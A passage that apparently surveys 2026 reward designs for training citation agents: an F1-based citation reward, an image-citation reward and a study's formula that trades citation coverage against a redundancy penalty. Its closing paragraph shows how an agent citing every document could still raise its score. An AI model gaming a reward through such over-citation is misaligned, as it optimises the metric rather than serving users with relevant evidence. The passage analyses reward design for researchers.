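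Other rewards measure precision as well as coverage. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), 60% of the citation reward is an F1 score, which falls if many of the citations are irrelevant, and the other 40% is for format. *MCite-RL* (2026) trains agents to cite parts of images. It combines exact match with rewards for covering the evidence during the search and for the accuracy of the final citation. An agent that selected a whole page would cover the evidence but score poorly on accuracy.

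The July 2026 study *To Answer or to Abstain* penalises unnecessary citations explicitly. An LLM judge gives each attempt a coverage score $R_{\mathrm{cov}}$ for the share of the required evidence that it cites. The judge also rates how many of its citations are repetitive or irrelevant: none, under a quarter, up to half, or more than half. The penalty $R_{\mathrm{red}}$ ranges from 0 for a clean list to 1 for the worst. Training then favours attempts with a high value of

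$$A=2\,W(R_o)+3\,W(R_{\mathrm{cov}})-W(R_{\mathrm{red}})$$

where $R_o$ is the reward for answering correctly or abstaining, and $W$ expresses each score as the number of standard deviations above or below the average of 16 attempts at the same question.

With these weights, over-citing can still raise the score if the added coverage outweighs the redundancy penalty. Suppose two attempts give the same answer, but one cites every document it found. If that puts its coverage one standard deviation above average and its redundancy two above, it gains three points for coverage and loses two for redundancy. The study's main comparisons vary the reward for abstaining, so they do not show how much the penalty reduced over-citation.
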